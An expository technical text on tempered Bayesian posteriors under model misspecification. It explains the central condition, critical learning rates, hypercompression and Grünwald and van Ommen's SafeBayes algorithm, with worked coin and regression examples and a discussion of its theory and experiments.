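Take the class $N(\theta,1)$ and data from $N(\theta^*,4)$ again. Let $\delta=\theta-\theta^*$ and $u=x-\theta^*$. The log likelihood ratio is $u\delta-\delta^2/2$, and since $u$ is normal with variance 4,

$$\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^\eta\big]=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\delta^2(4\eta-1)\Big).$$

This is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 1/4, whatever δ is. At η = 1 and δ = 1, the average ratio is about 4.5 per observation.

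At η = 1/4, the rate that gave the posterior the right width, the reweighted density $q_\theta$ is $N(\theta,4)$, which has the true variance. If the true variance is 0.25 instead, the same calculation gives a critical rate of 4, so standard Bayes (η = 1) is well inside the safe range.

Near the best-in-class value, any smooth one-parameter model behaves similarly. Expanding the average for small δ gives

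$$\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^\eta\big]\approx1-\tfrac12\eta\,\delta^2\,(V-\eta\Lambda),$$

where $V$ is the curvature of the expected log loss and Λ the variance of the score. The critical rate can be no higher than $V/\Lambda$, which is 1/4 here. It can be much lower, because the expansion covers only hypotheses close to $\theta^*$, and distant ones may impose a stricter limit.

### Two wrong coins

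A pair of distant hypotheses shows what happens above the critical rate. Suppose one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, with equal prior weights, and the true probability is 0.55. The 0.7 hypothesis is best in class. Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.3 hypothesis by 3/7, and each tail multiplies them by 7/3. With $r=(7/3)^\eta$, the central condition becomes

$$\frac{0.55}{r}+0.45\,r\le1,$$

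which holds for $r$ between 1 and 0.55/0.45. Taking logs gives the critical rate:

$$\bar\eta=\frac{\log(0.55/0.45)}{\log(0.7/0.3)}=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(0.55)}{\operatorname{logit}(0.7)}\approx0.24.$$

The worse hypothesis leads whenever there have been more tails than heads. The chance that tails ever get one ahead is 0.45/0.55. To get ten ahead, they must gain one more toss ten times, which has probability $(0.45/0.55)^{10}$, or about 13%. Standard Bayes then gives the worse hypothesis odds of $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800 to 1. If the 0.7 hypothesis were true, odds that misleading would occur in only about one sequence in 4,800, rather than more than one in eight.

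At the critical rate, the same lead gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, and 7.4 is the reciprocal of 13%. The posterior is then no more certain than the probability of such a lead justifies. The match is exact because Ville's inequality holds with equality in this example. Odds of $K$ to 1 against the better hypothesis occur at some point with probability $1/K$, for every $K$ that a whole number of tosses can produce.

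The same calculation for other true probabilities gives the following:

| True probability of heads | Critical rate | Chance that tails ever lead by ten | Odds for the worse hypothesis at that lead, at the critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.02% | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.7% | 58 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.24 | 13% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.05 | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |

Standard Bayes gives 4,800 to 1 in every row, since it depends only on the tosses and the two hypotheses.

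This caution slows learning. When the true probability of heads is 0.55, the number of heads minus the number of tails grows by 0.1 per toss on average. Standard Bayes then typically needs about 54 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the better hypothesis, and the critical rate needs about 230. When there are two hypotheses and one is clearly better, standard Bayes also settles on it eventually. Its overconfidence in the wrong coin is therefore temporary, though a decision made while it lasts may be irreversible.

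### When two hypotheses tie

If the true probability is 0.5, neither hypothesis is better. Bengio and colleagues use this case to show that their convergence result fails when the truth has no prior weight. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.85 with equal probability, so the log odds follow a random walk without drift. The walk almost surely crosses every bound in both directions infinitely often, with swings on the scale of $\sqrt{2n\log\log n}$. The posterior puts nearly all its weight on one coin, later on the other, and keeps switching forever. If only one of the two theories implied that an action was harmful, a harm estimator's warnings would come and go without any evidence for the change.

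The fallback result, that the posterior converges to the set of closest theories, does not help here. Both coins belong to that set, and the result does not constrain how the posterior divides its weight between them.

The critical rate is zero because the average tempered ratio, $\cosh(0.85\,\eta)$, exceeds 1 for every positive η. A small fixed rate therefore only delays the false certainty. After 10,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 100, so the odds are about $e^{85}$ to 1 under standard Bayes and 2.3 to 1 at η = 0.01. After four million tosses, the typical odds are about 20 million to 1 even at η = 0.01.

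The remedy is to lower the rate as data accumulate, recomputing the posterior from the original prior each time. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the log odds have a standard deviation of 0.85 at every sample size. The largest swings over the whole sequence still grow, but only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, which is about 2.5 after a billion tosses. The posterior can still learn at this rate. If the truth is 0.55, its odds for the better coin are typically about 4,800 to 1 after 10,000 tosses, much lower than the $e^{200}$ to 1 reached at the critical rate.

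*Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) gives a relaxed central condition that covers ties. It allows the average to exceed 1 by a margin that depends on the rate:

$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^\eta\big]\le\epsilon(\eta).$$

For the tied coins ε(η) is about 0.36η. Over $n$ tosses, the log of the average odds then grows to about $0.36\,\eta^2n$, which stays bounded only if η shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Intermediate cases depend on how the mean square of a hypothesis's excess loss compares with its mean. If the mean square is at most $B$ times the mean to the power κ, for κ between 0 and 1, the margin for small η is

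$$\epsilon(\eta)=\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,(B\eta\kappa)^{1/(1-\kappa)}.$$

At κ = 1/2 the margin is $B^2\eta^2/4$, and by the same reasoning η has to shrink only like $n^{-1/3}$. As κ approaches 1, the margin disappears for small enough η, so a fixed learning rate suffices. As κ approaches 0, the margin approaches $B\eta$, as with the tied coins.

Near-ties between similar hypotheses are harmless. In the normal example, as a mean approaches $\theta^*$, its forecasts approach those of $\theta^*$, so the average excess loss and the average squared excess loss shrink together. The critical rate becomes very small when hypotheses with very different forecasts perform almost equally well.

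### Mixtures that beat every member

An even mixture of the 0.7 and 0.3 coins gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the true probability of heads is 0.55, the mixture's expected log loss is 0.693 per toss, compared with 0.738 for the better coin alone and 0.823 for the worse one. Putting 62.5% of the weight on the 0.7 coin raises the mixture's forecast to the true probability of 0.55.

This can happen because the class is not convex, meaning that mixtures of its members can fall outside it. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best-in-class hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. A convex class can only be misspecified in the benign way. The distinction coincides with whether the central condition holds at η = 1. To see one direction, mix a small share ε of $p_\theta$ into $p_{\theta^*}$. The expected log loss changes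 by about

$$-\epsilon\,\big(\mathbf{E}^*[R_\theta]-1\big),$$

so if the average ratio exceeds 1, the mixture improves on the best hypothesis. For the other direction, suppose that no ratio averages more than 1. Then the ratio of any mixture to $p_{\theta^*}$ also averages at most 1, and by Jensen's inequality the mixture's expected log loss is no lower. Bad misspecification therefore means a critical rate below 1. In the reweighted class the misspecification disappears, because $q_{\theta^*}$ is the truth and no mixture can be closer to the truth than that.

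Linear regression with normal errors is also a nonconvex set of distributions, because a mixture of two normal distributions with different means can have two peaks and no single distribution in the model does. This is less obvious because the average of two coefficient vectors is another coefficient vector.

The mixture matters because standard Bayes forecasts with one, and its forecasts come with a guarantee that needs no true hypothesis. The probability that Bayes assigns to the whole data set is the prior average of the likelihoods, and this is at least the best-in-class hypothesis's own contribution to the average. Taking minus the log,

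$$\text{total log loss of Bayes}\le\text{total log loss of }\theta^*+\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}.$$

For the two coins, the last term is 0.69 regardless of the number of tosses. For continuous parameters, it is typically $(k/2)\log n$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains $\theta^*$. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the general result to Barron's 1998 work.

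It would be natural to conclude that the posterior must end up near the best-in-class hypothesis, because its forecasts do at least about as well. But the forecasts can do well for another reason. The posterior may hold hypotheses that are all bad individually and whose mixture is better than the best of them. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the Bayesian forecasts have a lower total log loss than the best-in-class hypothesis. (The name comes from data compression, where log loss measures the length of a code.)

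If the analyst's model and prior were right, hypercompression would be almost impossible. If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from that hypothesis, the ratio of the data's Bayesian probability to their probability under the hypothesis averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the Bayesian log loss is lower than the hypothesis's by $K$ units or more is then at most $e^{-K}$. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, the Bayesian log loss was more than 30 units lower at about 90 observations, which had a probability below $e^{-30}$ under the analyst's assumptions. An analyst can run this kind of check without knowing the truth, by comparing the Bayesian forecasts with the fit of individual hypotheses.

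### A posterior that never recovers

With two coins, standard Bayes soon stops mixing them, because the data come to favor one. With infinitely many hypotheses, it may never stop mixing. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent in a classification problem: its error rate stays above that of the best hypothesis at every sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen call the problem simple but unnatural, and note that some of the observations are too easy, as in their regression experiment.

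A simplified example shows how the easy observations cause the failure. Each observation has a label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an infinite list of binary clues. Clue 0 matches the label 80% of the time, independently of everything else. Half of the observations are easy, and on these all the other clues match the label. On the hard half, each of the other clues is an independent coin flip, so each matches the label 75% of the time overall. Hypothesis $j$ gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that matches clue $j$. Hypothesis 0 is the best of these hypotheses and has half the prior weight. The rest is spread over the other hypotheses, with weights that decline slowly, like $1/(j\log^2 j)$.

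Hypothesis 0 has an expected log loss of 0.500 per observation, and each of the others has 0.570. But the average of the others' forecasts has a lower loss than hypothesis 0. On an easy observation they all agree, and the average gives the right label probability 0.8. On a hard one they split about evenly, and the average gives it 0.5. The average is therefore less confident on hard observations, which none of these hypotheses can achieve alone. Its expected log loss is $(0.223+0.693)/2=0.458$, which is 0.042 lower than that of hypothesis 0.

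After 1,000 observations this advantage has multiplied the odds for the group by $e^{42}$, less a penalty that grows only like $\log n$. The posterior therefore moves away from the best hypothesis for good, even though that hypothesis started with half the weight, and it does not settle on any other. At any sample size, the weight is on a vast number of clues that have matched most of the hard labels so far by luck, which does not carry over to the next hard observation. A classifier that follows the posterior's majority is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 20% for hypothesis 0.

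An analyst who only needs averaged forecasts with a low log loss has no reason to leave η = 1. Grünwald and van Ommen make the same point about their regression problem in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*. Setting η = 1 does harm in tasks where a good log loss guarantees good performance only for members of the model class, such as classification here or squared error in regression. A hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior also does badly, with a log loss of 0.570 on new data. SafeBayes uses the gap between this loss and that of the averaged forecast to find a better rate.

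Tempering helps because it lowers a group's weight when its members disagree, and this group's members disagree on every hard observation. At η = 0.5 the group falls behind hypothesis 0 by 0.005 per observation, so the posterior concentrates on hypothesis 0. The switch to hypothesis 0 happens at η of about 0.59. A smaller learning rate here changes where the posterior concentrates as well as how wide it is.

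The critical rate in this example is lower, at about 0.21. The central condition is sufficient for concentration but not necessary. It limits an average that rare data sets can dominate, whereas concentration depends on what typically happens. The condition is also not needed in the two-coin example, where standard Bayes finds the better coin in the long run with a learning rate more than four times the critical rate.

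### What the concentration theorems require

When observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, Grünwald and van Ommen identify only two ways in which a posterior can fail to concentrate around the best hypothesis in the model. One is hypercompression, or a milder form of it in which the mixture only matches the best hypothesis. The other is too little prior weight near the best hypothesis, which no learning rate can fix. The theorems for generalized posteriors therefore all assume enough prior weight near the target. They differ in their other assumptions and in how much they guarantee when the model is wrong.

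*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2019) covers rates below 1 and allows misspecification. Its condition concerns the prior weight near the KL-best hypothesis. Under misspecification it measures how far a hypothesis is from the best one by

$$-\frac{1}{1-\eta}\log\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^\eta\big].$$

This is a sensible distance only if it is never negative, which is the central condition again. For the 0.3 coin, it is about −0.09 when the true probability is 0.55 and η = 0.5, so a bound on it does not limit that coin's weight. A power below 1 is therefore enough when the model is correct, but not always when it is wrong.

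Alquier and Ridgway (2020), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, also work with rates below 1, and extend the theory to the simpler distributions that analysts often compute in place of an exact posterior. Their approach gives a bound under misspecification that does without the central condition. It concerns distance from the truth itself, measured by the Rényi divergence

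$$D_\eta(P_\theta,P^*)=-\frac1{1-\eta}\log\int p_\theta^\eta\,(p^*)^{1-\eta}dx.$$

If the best-in-class hypothesis has prior weight $\pi(\theta^*)$, a bound of this kind reads

$$\mathbf{E}^*\!\left[\int D_\eta(P_\theta,P^*)\,\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta\right]\le\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}D(P^*\,\|\,P_{\theta^*})+\frac{\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))}{(1-\eta)\,n}.$$

The last term vanishes as data accumulate, but the first does not unless the model is correct. For the two coins with a true probability of 0.55 and η = 0.5, the first term is 0.050, while the divergences of the better and worse coins from the truth are 0.024 and 0.066. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows an average weight of 61% on the worse coin. It guarantees that the posterior stays reasonably near the truth if the class is near the truth, so it is useful when the class is only slightly wrong.

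Grünwald and Mehta (2020), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove concentration on the best-in-class hypothesis itself, for Gibbs posteriors as well as tempered likelihoods. They assume the central condition or a relaxed version of it, and a learning rate below the critical one. They also assume that bad hypotheses can be detected from the data, which fails if a hypothesis's excess loss comes almost entirely from extremely rare, extremely large losses. A sample of ordinary size would contain none of those losses, so the hypothesis would look as good as the best one at any learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen, writing about an earlier version of this work, call the extra conditions very weak and say that a finite third moment of the true distribution is enough in their regression setting.

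An analyst can't determine which learning rate to use from these results alone, because the critical rate depends on an average under the unknown true distribution. In the coin example, changing the true probability from 0.55 to 0.51 cuts the critical rate by a factor of five.

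## How does SafeBayes choose the learning rate, and does it work?

SafeBayes evaluates each learning rate by how well it would have predicted the existing data. It differs from ordinary Bayesian practice mainly in the kind of prediction it scores. Grünwald published the algorithm in 2012, and he and van Ommen later tested it on regression problems where standard Bayes fails.

### Two ways to score a forecast

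An analyst might try to learn η as Bayesians learn other unknowns, by asking which value makes the data most probable. Under any probability model, minus the log of the probability of a whole data set is the sum of the log losses from forecasting each observation using the ones before it:

$$-\log p(x_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

Grünwald and van Ommen take from work by Dawid and Rissanen in 1984 the idea that Bayesian model comparison is therefore a forecasting contest. If several models start with equal weight, the one with the most posterior weight is the one whose forecasts had the lowest total log loss. Empirical Bayes, which sets a tuning parameter to the value that makes the data most probable, runs the same contest between values of the parameter. For the learning rate, the score to minimize would be

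$$\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid x_{1:i-1})}\big[p_\theta(x_i)\big].$$

Choosing the rate by this score tends to give a value near 1 even when the model is wrong. In the earlier example with infinitely many clues, rates above 0.59 score better because the posterior stays spread over the bad clues, and the averaged forecast then loses 0.458 per observation instead of 0.500.

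SafeBayes swaps the logarithm and the average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid x_{1:i-1})}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_i)\big].$$

This is the expected total loss of an analyst who draws one hypothesis from the posterior before each observation and forecasts with that hypothesis alone. In the clue example, a hypothesis drawn from the spread-out posterior has a loss of 0.570 per observation, so the rates below 0.59 now give a lower loss, at 0.500.

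The same reasoning applies to any model class. No hypothesis in the class has a lower expected loss than the best one, so drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior can't give a lower expected loss either. The new score is low only if the posterior puts most of its weight on hypotheses that are individually good.

### The mixability gap

The difference between the two losses at $\eta=1$ is the mixability gap:

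$$\delta_i=\mathbf{E}_{\theta}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_i)\big]-\Big(-\log\mathbf{E}_{\theta}\big[p_\theta(x_i)\big]\Big).$$

Both averages use the posterior from the first $i-1$ observations. The negative logarithm is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average. The gap is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if all hypotheses with posterior weight gave the observation the same probability.

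If the coins with heads probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 have equal weights, the averaged forecast is 0.5, and its loss is 0.693 on any toss. The forecast of a randomly drawn coin has a loss of 0.357 or 1.204, which averages to 0.780, so the gap is 0.087. The gap is at most 0.005 if one coin has 99% of the weight, and below 0.0002 if the weights are equal but the heads probabilities are 0.70 and 0.69. The gap thus measures disagreement about the next observation, so uncertainty among hypotheses that predict the same thing adds nothing to it.

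The gap can be close to zero at most moments and still add up to a large total. Grünwald and van Ommen show this in their 2014 technical report with two equally bad coins and a true probability of 0.5. At a typical moment the posterior is nearly certain of one coin, so the gap is close to zero. But the counts of heads and tails are equal about 80 times on average in 10,000 tosses, and each time the posterior returns to equal weights, so the total gap grows like $\sqrt n$. The report also proves that an analyst who believes the model and prior should expect the total to grow far more slowly, roughly like a power of $\log n$. The proof assumes a countable class, bounded likelihood ratios and a prior whose weights fall fast enough. A large total gap is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, and an analyst can compute it without knowing the truth.

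To see how SafeBayes trades this disagreement against speed of learning, split its score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\frac1\eta\log\int\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(x_i)^\eta\,d\theta}_{\text{mix loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Delta_\eta}_{\text{total gap at rate }\eta}$$

The mix loss is the total loss of a tempered averaged forecast, which is the ordinary averaged forecast at $\eta=1$. If the best-in-class hypothesis has prior weight $\pi(\theta^*)$, the mix loss exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most $\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\pi(\theta^*)}$. For a prior weight of one half, this maximum excess is 0.69 at $\eta=1$ and 6.9 at $\eta=0.1$. Lowering the rate raises the mix loss because the posterior learns more slowly, but it reduces the upper limit on the gap. SafeBayes seeks the rate that minimizes the sum of the mix loss and the gap.

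### The algorithm step by step

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use 25 candidate rates, from 1 down to $2^{-8}$ (about 0.004), each smaller than the last by a factor of $2^{1/3}$. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start from the prior, with a running score of zero.
2. Compute the generalized posterior from the observations before the next one.
3. Average the hypotheses' log losses on the next observation, using the posterior weights, and add the result to the score.
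4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.

SafeBayes then picks the rate with the lowest score, choosing the largest if several tie. The analyst uses that rate to compute a generalized posterior from all the data.

Suppose the first toss of a coin is heads. The weight on the 0.7 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at $\eta=1$, but only to 0.55 at $\eta=0.25$. If the next toss is also heads, the score increases by 0.611 at $\eta=1$ and by 0.736 at $\eta=0.25$. Lower scores are better, so the higher rate does better. If the next toss is tails, the increases are 0.950 and 0.825, and the lower rate does better. A higher rate shifts the weights further after each toss, which helps only when that toss is a good guide to the next one.

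With 1,000 observations and 25 learning rates, the algorithm must compute 25,000 posteriors. This is fast when a formula updates the posterior after each observation, as in linear regression with the usual priors. For many other models, each posterior requires a simulation, and the computing time becomes a serious obstacle.

The procedure above is the R version, for "randomized". The I version, for "in-model", scores the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior means, instead of averaging the losses of all hypotheses. For linear regression with unknown noise variance, Grünwald and van Ommen give the R version's loss on the next response $y$ with covariates $x$ as

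$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\bar\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-x\bar\beta)^2}{2\bar\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\,x\,\Sigma\,x^\top$$

plus a small remainder. Here $\bar\beta$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ are the posterior means of the coefficients and the noise variance, and Σ is the matrix from the earlier regression formulas, which gives the spread of the posterior over the coefficients. The I version drops the last term and the remainder. That term becomes larger with more covariates and smaller with more data or a higher learning rate.

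If the analyst fixes the noise variance in advance, the I version picks the rate with the smallest total squared prediction error. In the R version, if the fixed variance is much larger than the real errors, the last term dominates the score and pushes the rate up regardless of the data. In one of the 2014 experiments, this made the R version worse than standard Bayes in small samples. The I version avoids this problem but needs a posterior mean that makes sense as a hypothesis. For the 0.7 and 0.3 coins, the mean is 0.5, which is not in the class.

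### Misleading odds that the score does not penalize

SafeBayes does not always bring the learning rate down to the critical rate. With the 0.7 and 0.3 coins and a true probability of 0.55, the critical rate is 0.24, but the algorithm's score is lowest on average at $\eta=1$. Only the weight on the worse coin raises the expected score. Heads are more likely to lead by any given number than tails are, so a higher learning rate, which responds more strongly to a lead, reduces that weight on average. An analyst using $\eta=1$ would still run the risk, calculated earlier, of very high odds for the worse coin.

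If the true probability is 0.5, a hypothesis drawn from any posterior over the two coins has an expected loss of 0.780. Every learning rate then has the same expected score, so the one SafeBayes picks depends on chance. An analyst who checked the mixability gap separately would still see the problem, because the gap is large.

Both results follow from what the score measures. SafeBayes lowers the learning rate when the posterior keeps putting weight on hypotheses that predict badly, as in the clue example, but it is not designed to calibrate the stated odds.

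### The regression experiments

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use a nested series of linear regressions. The first has no covariates, the next has one, and so on up to 50, or 100 in a second set of runs. Each assumes normal noise with constant variance. The prior gives the simpler models somewhat more weight, but equal weights made no visible difference. The coefficients and the noise variance have standard priors.

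In the control experiment, the model is correct, and the response is 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates plus noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation is "easy" with probability 1/2, meaning that the response and all covariates are exactly zero. Otherwise it follows the same regression as before, but with noise variance 1/20. The overall noise variance is therefore still 1/40, and the regression with four covariates is still the best in the model class. The model's only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same everywhere. The data contain no outliers, and the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression function.

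Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. At each sample size they recorded the expected squared error on new data, the number of covariates in the most probable model, and the learning rates SafeBayes chose. They also divided the actual expected squared error by the error the posterior predicted. A ratio above 1 means the method is overconfident.

Standard Bayes did very well on every measure when the model was correct, and raising the maximum from 50 covariates to 100 made almost no difference. When the model was wrong, it moved to models with far too many covariates, predicted badly and was overconfident. In the 2014 report, its average squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis up to about 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with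 an unlimited number of covariates, though they stress that their experiments don't prove this.

Both versions of SafeBayes were slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. In the wrong-model experiment, half the observations carry almost no information, so even a good method should need about twice as many to reach a given error, and SafeBayes needed about that many. It quickly found the model with four covariates without first trying much larger ones. Adding 50 more irrelevant covariates hardly affected SafeBayes.

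In the 2014 report, with 100 observations, the mix loss fell steadily as η rose toward 1, but the gap jumped at about $\eta=0.5$. The score, which is their sum, was therefore lowest just below the jump, so SafeBayes chose a rate close to 0.4 on most runs.

A simpler version of the experiment has a single input between −1 and 1. The models are polynomials of degree up to 50, and the correct regression function is zero everywhere. In a sample of 100 observations, about 50 were easy points at the origin, exactly on the correct function. Standard Bayes fitted a wavy curve to the noise. SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and did very well. Standard Bayes also did very well after the researchers removed the easy points, which had made its predictions worse.

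### How far the failure depends on the set-up

Grünwald and van Ommen called their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen", and their 2014 report varies it in many ways. The following changes show most clearly when standard Bayes gets into trouble:

| Change to the wrong-model experiment | Standard Bayes | SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the points are easy instead of half | Smaller errors and faster recovery | As good as before |
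| Easy points vary a little instead of being exact zeros | The same failure on a smaller scale | Still better |
| The four real coefficients are ten times larger | Finds the right model soon after 50 observations | About the same error |
| A recommended prior that is less informative for larger models | Works quite well | I version as good, R version somewhat worse |
| The same prior, with three quarters of the points easy | Errors about 20 times larger than before | Works well |

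The third row matters most for judging how general the result is, because it shows that when the real effects were large compared with the noise, the misspecification did little lasting harm and SafeBayes gained nothing in squared error. The last two rows show that a better prior can hide the problem without removing it, so an analyst who does not know how badly the model is wrong cannot rely on the prior alone.

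The results also depend on the first few predictions, which can be very poor and dominate a cumulative score for a long time. Scoring only the second half of the sample made little difference in most experiments but clearly improved the R version under the less informative priors. Grünwald and van Ommen treat this as an idea to explore, since one half is an arbitrary choice.

### Cross-validation and learning the rate by Bayes

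Another version of the wrong-model experiment used a single regression with 50 covariates instead of a choice between models. It used Bayesian ridge regression, in which the prior pulls all coefficients toward zero. In this setting, a generalized posterior with rate η gives the same predictions as a standard posterior whose prior variance for the coefficients is η times as large. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can therefore learn this prior variance from the data without tempering.

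Empirical Bayes is a respected way to choose the learning rate η, and in this experiment it performed best on every measure when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, it failed badly because it scores the averaged forecast, and giving η a prior made essentially no difference.

SafeBayes also beat standard Bayes with $\eta=1$ in the correct-model ridge experiment, which surprised the researchers. In follow-up experiments, they traced this to the prior, whose typical coefficients were much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, standard Bayes was at least as good as any other method. SafeBayes then usually chose a rate of 1/2 or 1/4, which made it slightly less accurate. A low chosen rate therefore doesn't prove that the model is misspecified, because SafeBayes can also choose one when the prior is poor, or even when the model and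 prior are both correct.

The I version of SafeBayes usually had lower squared error but overestimated its own errors. Such underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence. The R version estimated its errors more accurately, but in the ridge experiments its error did not fall steadily with more data. The ratio reflects the average size of forecast errors, so it does not show that credible intervals have the right coverage.

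The success of cross-validation, which tests predictions on observations left out of the fit, depended on the loss used. When Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose η by squared error, predictions were about as accurate as with SafeBayes, but the estimates of that accuracy were slightly worse. When they used the log loss of the averaged forecast, cross-validation failed in the same way as empirical Bayes. Leaving observations out does not prevent this failure if the score measures how well the mixture predicts instead of how well the individual hypotheses in it predict.

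They also tried common methods for choosing the number of covariates. AIC, which penalizes each parameter, did about as badly as standard Bayes and recovered less well. BIC, which penalizes parameters more heavily, and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right model. None of these methods matched SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations.

### What the 2012 theorem proves

Grünwald proved the main theorem about SafeBayes in 2012, for model classes with finitely or infinitely many parameters. It concerns the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at least some $\delta>0$. As Grünwald and van Ommen restate it, the total weight of these hypotheses in the posterior, at the learning rate SafeBayes picks, goes to zero with probability 1 as data accumulate, however small $\delta$ is. In several settings, with a suitable prior,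 the posterior also converges as fast as any method can guarantee.

Like all such results, the theorem requires enough prior weight near the best hypothesis. It also has two awkward conditions. One is that the likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses must stay below a fixed limit. This holds for the two coins, where the ratio never exceeds 7/3. It fails for normal distributions, since the ratio of $N(1,1)$ to $N(0,1)$ at $x$ is $e^{x-1/2}$, which has no upper limit. The theorem therefore does not cover the regression experiments that are the main evidence for SafeBayes.

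The other condition is that the analyst must use an average of all the posteriors obtained along the way:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_{\hat\eta}(\theta\mid x_{1:i}).$$

Averaging the posteriors gives the posterior after one observation as much weight as the posterior after all of them, which has no Bayesian justification. In the experiments, averaging improved standard Bayes considerably when the model was wrong, but not enough to compete with SafeBayes. It made the SafeBayes results smoother but not consistently better. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that only the method of proof requires averaging.

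Grünwald and Mehta's later concentration results need neither condition, but they do not prove that SafeBayes finds a rate below the critical one. Grünwald and van Ommen say that relying on the algorithm outside the conditions of the 2012 theorem takes "a leap of faith", and they list a proof as a major open problem.

### Other regression models and real data

de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, extended both the theory and the experiments. Generalized linear models include ordinary regression and also logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers prove that in these models the central condition holds for some positive learning rate, under reasonable further conditions, if extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. A yes-or-no outcome always satisfies this requirement, because it has only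 two possible values. The noise may otherwise be very different from what the model assumes.

If the critical rate is positive, the convergence results for generalized posteriors apply. The bound that de Heide and colleagues use contains the factor $\eta/(\bar\eta-\eta)$, where $\bar\eta$ is a rate at which the central condition holds. This factor is 1 at half of $\bar\eta$ and 9 at nine tenths of it, so the guarantee is much weaker for a rate just below $\bar\eta$. The result applies to a suitable fixed rate and does not establish whether SafeBayes picks one.

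They also tested the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favors coefficients near zero more strongly than ridge regression does. This prior prevented overfitting in Grünwald and van Ommen's original problem, but not when de Heide and colleagues replaced the covariates with sine and cosine waves of a single input. The correct function was again zero, and about half the points were noiseless. With 50 observations, the standard posterior put most of its weight on functions with many nonzero coefficients, although the prior favored the correct one. At $\eta=0.25$ the results were excellent.

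The cause was visible in the variance of the forecasts. Each hypothesis in the model has a noise variance that is constant across inputs, but the variance of the standard Bayesian forecast was small near the data and large elsewhere. At $\eta=0.25$ it was almost constant, so the averaged forecast was close to the forecast of a single hypothesis. An analyst can also check on real data whether the forecast variance is close to constant.

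De Heide and colleagues report a similar failure of standard logistic regression on simulated data. On two real data sets, they found generalized Bayes with a suitable learning rate did much better than the standard Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe, another method that shrinks most coefficients toward zero. They also derived methods for sampling from the lasso and logistic posteriors, which have no simple formula.

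Other evidence from real data is mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen describe a preliminary 2016 study by de Heide of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. The noise in both data sets appeared to vary, and SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard Bayes, which overfitted. They also cite good results from SafeBayes-like methods in random forests, which combine many decision trees, and in forecasts of electricity use.

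Grünwald and van Ommen's 2014 report mentions a less favorable test from 2013, in which Jansen applied a relative of SafeBayes to the Bayesian lasso. Standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of the real data sets he tried. But his method scored squared error while leaving the noise variance free, which neither version of SafeBayes does, and it also did poorly in Grünwald and van Ommen's own wrong-model experiment, so the test is weaker evidence against SafeBayes than it seems. The favorable results are also limited, because they cover only a few data sets, some of which the researchers chose because standard Bayes fails on them. They show that the problem occurs outside simulations, but not how often.

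### Objections to the repair

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that an analyst would probably notice that half the data in their example are exact zeros, and that building a better model is often the right answer. They defend SafeBayes for cases where a model is clearly wrong but contains a hypothesis that is good enough for the task. For example, a regression with constant noise may describe the average response well even if the noise varies. Standard Bayes may fail to find that hypothesis, and a smaller learning rate can help without anyone having to model the noise. The lower rate also succeeded on less extreme data, which supports this defense, but improving the model is still preferable when the analyst can see what is wrong with it.

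In these experiments, standard Bayes eventually recovers whenever the number of covariates is finite, but an analyst has a fixed amount of data and can't count on having enough. The required sample also grew with the number of irrelevant covariates, so analysts who include extra covariates to be safe may need more data.

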